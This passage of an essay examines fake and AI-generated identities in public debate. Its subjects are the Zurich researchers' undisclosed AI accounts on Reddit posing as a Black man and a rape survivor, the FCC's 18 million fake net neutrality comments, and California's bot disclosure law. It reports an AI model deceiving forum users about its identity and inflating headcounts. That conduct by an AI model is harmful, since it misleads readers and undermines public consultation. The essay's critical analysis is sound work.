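These figures probably make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted, and excluding the rest could have skewed the rates. The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, which is about 8%. The human figure is also an average over all direct replies to posts, including careless ones, and the team did not randomly assign posts to human commenters. Personalising the replies made almost no difference. Similarly, in later experiments with 76,977 participants, Hackenburg and Tappin found that personalisation affected persuasion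 less than the models' training and prompting did.

The experiment also can't show how much the invented identities mattered, because none of the three kinds of reply excluded them or disclosed the AI. It didn't test a crowd either, since it measured whether single replies changed one person's mind. It is better evidence that people took the accounts for human users. According to the draft, no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Reddit, however, had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms before the moderators' announcement.

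Even one account like these can distort a headcount within a small group. If one of four real Black commenters in a discussion opposes Black Lives Matter, a reader sees one opponent in four. Adding an invented Black man who opposes it makes that two in five.

### Consent and false identity

The moderators filed an ethics complaint and called their forum "a decidedly human space". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, described the study as one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish.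 Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that they apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

The researchers argued that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. This defence has some merit. Paid volunteers in a laboratory know that someone is watching them, and it is useful to learn what bots can do before a hostile government finds out.

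But the defence does little to excuse how the team treated consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The moderators complained that the team later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The team's instructions to the profiling model also falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent". OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on its users.

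The lack of consent and the false identities are separate wrongs, and each could occur without the other. If a campaign group had run the invented rape survivor's account to win arguments, there would have been no research participants to ask for consent, but readers moved by his story would still have believed in a man who did not exist. If the researchers had posted under their own names while secretly profiling users and testing arguments on them, there would have been no invented people, but the users would still have been experimented on without their consent.

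Advance consent could have dealt with much of both problems. Volunteers might have agreed to encounter some artificial accounts over the next few months, but their consent would not have covered everyone else who read the same public threads.

One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against impersonation because they claimed to be a Black man and a sexual assault survivor when they were neither. But the accounts didn't copy any particular man, so the moderator's complaint is really about misleading the audience, and it can be made without calling the accounts impersonation.

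### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms in the United States, repealed its rules on net neutrality. Those rules had stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging for faster access to customers. The public sent more than 22 million comments on the proposal. In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, breaks down the total:

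| Who submitted them | Fake comments | Position | Whose names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working for a broadband industry campaign | More than 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people's |
| One 19-year-old student in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal | Unclear, many with foreign addresses |

The student's comments came from "individuals who did not exist" (New Statesman, 2021). The firms hired by the broadband campaign instead copied names and addresses they already held and claimed these people had agreed to take part. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* mentions a comment submitted under the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier. Another person whose name appeared on a comment wondered "what else has been said falsely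 under my name".

The attorney general's report counted both kinds of comment as fake, but the firms that were penalized had used real people's names. Three firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021. In 2023 three more agreed to pay $615,000, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that their comments had also used consumers' identities without consent. The student was not part of either settlement. The firms had also done this for money and vouched for consent they didn't have, so the settlements don't show that the law ignores invented commenters. But people like the Langsam family can go to an attorney general, and the student's invented citizens had nobody to do that for them.

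The broadband companies escaped penalties. Their group had spent $4.2 million on the campaign and its organisers had ignored warning signs, but investigators found no evidence that the companies had "direct knowledge of fraud".

The fake comments were almost evenly split, with about 9.3 million against repeal and 8.5 million for it. The commission still went ahead with the repeal, so the totals are poor evidence that fake comments changed its decision. The broadband campaign paid for comments so that the commission's chairman could, as an industry executive put it in an email, "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Invented names would have served that purpose as well as stolen ones.

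Scholars disagree about how much this matters. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (*Administrative Law Review*, 2022) calls all comments under false identities "malattributed". It concludes that such comments have not been found to violate federal law and are no crisis for American regulation. ProMarket (2021) argues that malattributed comments do real harm, but that comments from real people are valuable even when software wrote the text, because they show that those people hold the view.

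An agency that decides based on arguments can set aside a million copies of the same one, but its chairman then shouldn't cite the million as public support. Anyone who wants to use the number has to check whether the comments represent real people, and suspicious timing alone can't show that. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments on net neutrality arrived in the same second. That points to automation, but a campaign could also upload the views of 75,000 real members all at once.

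### Laws on undisclosed bots

California has a law aimed directly at accounts like the Ohio nurse's. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California if the user:

- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- does so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication; and
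- aims to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The user is not liable if a clear and conspicuous notice discloses that the account is a bot. A bot is covered even if it doesn't copy a real person, as with a wholly invented nurse.

The law's other conditions exclude most of the crowds described here. If California voters decide on a bypass by referendum, the law may well cover invented supporters, assuming the referendum counts as an election. If the town council decides, the law probably doesn't cover them, because there is no election and nobody is selling anything. The same goes for fake comments to a federal agency and for the Zurich accounts. The law also doesn't cover someone who runs 60 accounts by hand, because that person isn't using a bot.

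The requirement to deceive people about the *content* also makes the law hard to apply to a false headcount. An operator could argue that everything his bots wrote about traffic was accurate and that readers were wrong only about how many people had written it. The best reply is that "I have lived here for forty years" is also content, and it is false. But that reply fails if the invented supporters say nothing about themselves. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which proposed amending the law, stalled in committee that August.

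The EU's labelling rules could apply to the nurse's AI-generated portrait, and perhaps to her posts if they inform the public about local politics. But labelling each post doesn't correct the count of supporters unless someone subtracts the labelled accounts. A counter showing "90 in favour" will mislead people who never open the comments, even if 60 of the 90 are labelled.

### Anonymous speakers and extra speakers

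Rules against false profiles worry people who need to hide their names. A nurse who criticises her own hospital could lose her job, and a dissident could go to prison. Anonymity can also stop readers from dismissing an argument because of who made it. One reader of Retraction Watch's article defended the Zurich experiment on these grounds, arguing that the effect comes from the words and that "everybody posting in the Reddit is pseudonymous anyway".

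An operator who invents sixty residents makes one person look like sixty. A pseudonym hides a real person's identity without adding people to the count. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay even made three authors look like one when they defended the proposed US Constitution as "Publius". Forgery law similarly distinguishes a signer's assumed name from a signer who does not exist.

Readers can also question the person behind a pseudonym. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* argues that we can ask a human what they want, assess their motives and decide whether to trust them. If readers ask what happened next, an anonymous survivor can answer from memory or refuse, but software playing a survivor can only make up more of the story.

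Some real speakers do distort the count. A resident with five accounts adds four supporters who don't exist. A white man who posts "as a Black man" leaves the total correct but adds one to the number of Black men who seem to share his opinion. A resident with poor English who asks a chatbot to write her comment is correctly counted as one supporter if the comment expresses her view. Schroeder and colleagues think openly disclosed AI tools could help people who lack the time or language skills to take part.

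A forum can therefore keep its headcount accurate without publishing names, by privately checking that each account belongs to a different person and allowing one account per person in each discussion. But somebody has to hold the records, and a leak could expose the people who most needed to stay anonymous. That risk may be worth taking in a consultation on a bypass, where the council will look at how many people hold each view. It is much harder to justify in a support group for survivors of abuse, because no decision there depends on a headcount.
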